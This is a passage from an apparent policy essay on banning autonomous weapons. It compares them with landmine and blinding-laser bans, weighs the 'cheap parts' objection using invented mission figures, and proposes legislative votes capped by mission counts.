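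These withdrawals fit the game in which two states each do better by arming. The five countries kept their promise for more than a decade while a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and withdrew when having mines seemed more valuable. But about 160 states remain in the treaty, and most do not face a neighbour like Russia. A country that has destroyed its mines also has to make or buy new ones and train soldiers to lay them, so others get some warning even if it later breaks its promise.

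Blinding lasers were easier to give up because no army relied on them and the protocol still allowed useful lasers. Autonomous weapons as a whole are more like mines, since armies expect a great deal from them and already use some in air defence. Weapons that seek out people by themselves are closer to blinding lasers. Activists say they have appeared in a few conflicts, but they have not been widely deployed. This suggests that the ICRC's narrower ban has a better chance than a ban on all weapons that operate with humans off the loop, though not for very long.

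Blinding lasers were also easier to define. The laser protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so a state could keep a range-finder that might blind someone. The experts rejected this kind of test for autonomous weapons, perhaps because software makes a weapon's purpose easy to change, so that a drone that looks for trucks can be reprogrammed to look for people.

### Cheap parts and unscrupulous users

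Critics of a ban point out that anyone can buy a small drone, a camera and a computer, and that recognition software is easy to copy. Nobody can prohibit these parts, because farmers and film-makers use them too. The critics conclude that a ban would disarm only the states that obey it.

We can test this with the invented figures for the defence minister's three users. Over 50 missions, the militia was expected to make 30 wrongful attacks with captured munitions and 10 with older weapons, so the captured munitions added an average of 0.4 wrongful attacks per mission.

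If the army and the ally both obey a ban and keep their older weapons, the militia has no stock of banned weapons to capture and has to build its own.

| | Army | Ally | Militia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 3 | 10 | 30 | 43 |
| Ban, militia builds enough for 10 missions | 5 | 8 | 14 | 27 |
| Ban, militia builds enough for 50 missions | 5 | 8 | 30 | 43 |

In the second row, the militia breaks the ban, but the ban still prevents 16 wrongful attacks because the militia can't make many munitions without a state's factories. In the third row, it can make as many as it likes, and the ban achieves nothing. The objection about cheap parts is therefore right about weapons that anyone can assemble, but much weaker about those that depend on industry. The scrupulous may also lose something by refusing a ban, since the militia may capture their weapons.

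Under the ban, however, the careful army does not spare the two civilian vehicles that it would have spared with the munition. This should trouble anyone who believes that most autonomous weapons will belong to careful armies.

A rival state is a harder case than a militia. A country that withdraws from the landmine treaty needs months or years to rebuild its stocks, but one that has promised to keep a person in the loop may need only a software update to break that promise. It could train with approved drones for years and switch them to autonomous operation when a war began. Inspectors might find the prohibited software beforehand, but few states would let them read the code, and Türkiye has already ruled that out. A ban that covered hardware would be easier to check. For example, states could agree not to field weapons that have enough processing power to find people but no radio link,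 though engineers on both sides would soon look for ways around it.

This counts against relying on a ban between hostile great powers, but much less against a ban that keeps these weapons out of most armies, arms fairs and export catalogues, where the supply to everyone else begins.

### Voting on the war

A parliament can limit its own government without waiting for a rival or for 128 states to agree. Human control could extend beyond military operations to the democratic decision to fight, so that citizens and their representatives govern how much force their country uses as well as how it uses it. Just Security calls for a broader democratic debate about what autonomous weapons can and should do, and Walzer wanted citizens to debate the criteria for drone strikes, but a vote would go further than debate.

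American law already requires the defence department to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days and, until 2029, to report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Because these reports are about weapons, Congress could receive all of them without learning whether the weapons had led to more fighting.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days, with a possible 30 more for withdrawal, unless Congress authorises them. In 2011, after American aircraft and drones had been attacking targets in Libya for more than 60 days, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces were not on the ground and faced little danger. If that argument is sound, a government can avoid the vote that was supposed to restrain it by using weapons that keep its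 own soldiers safe.

Legislators could close this gap by making the vote depend on the force a country uses rather than on the danger to its own troops. For example, they might authorise 300 missions with the anti-tank munition and require a new vote before the 301st. At 0.01 wrongful attacks per mission, they would be accepting about three wrongful attacks, and the government would have to explain what the missions had replaced before it could fly a thousand. Neither a legal review nor a limit on the number of engagements in each operation produces such a decision. The vote would also suit a country that refuses to let its suppliers decide the matter, as the Pentagon refused in its dispute with Anthropic.

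A vote would not guarantee restraint. The people a strike kills abroad have no say in it, and voters who face no danger may approve whatever the government proposes. A country under invasion can't stop to count missions, so the rule would need an exception for self-defence, and governments describe many of their wars as self-defence. The rule would not bind dictators, and their neighbours might feel unable to accept limits that the dictators had not. Legislators would also need honest figures for missions flown and missions considered. Armies tend to keep these figures secret, and they tend not to record the missions they decided against.
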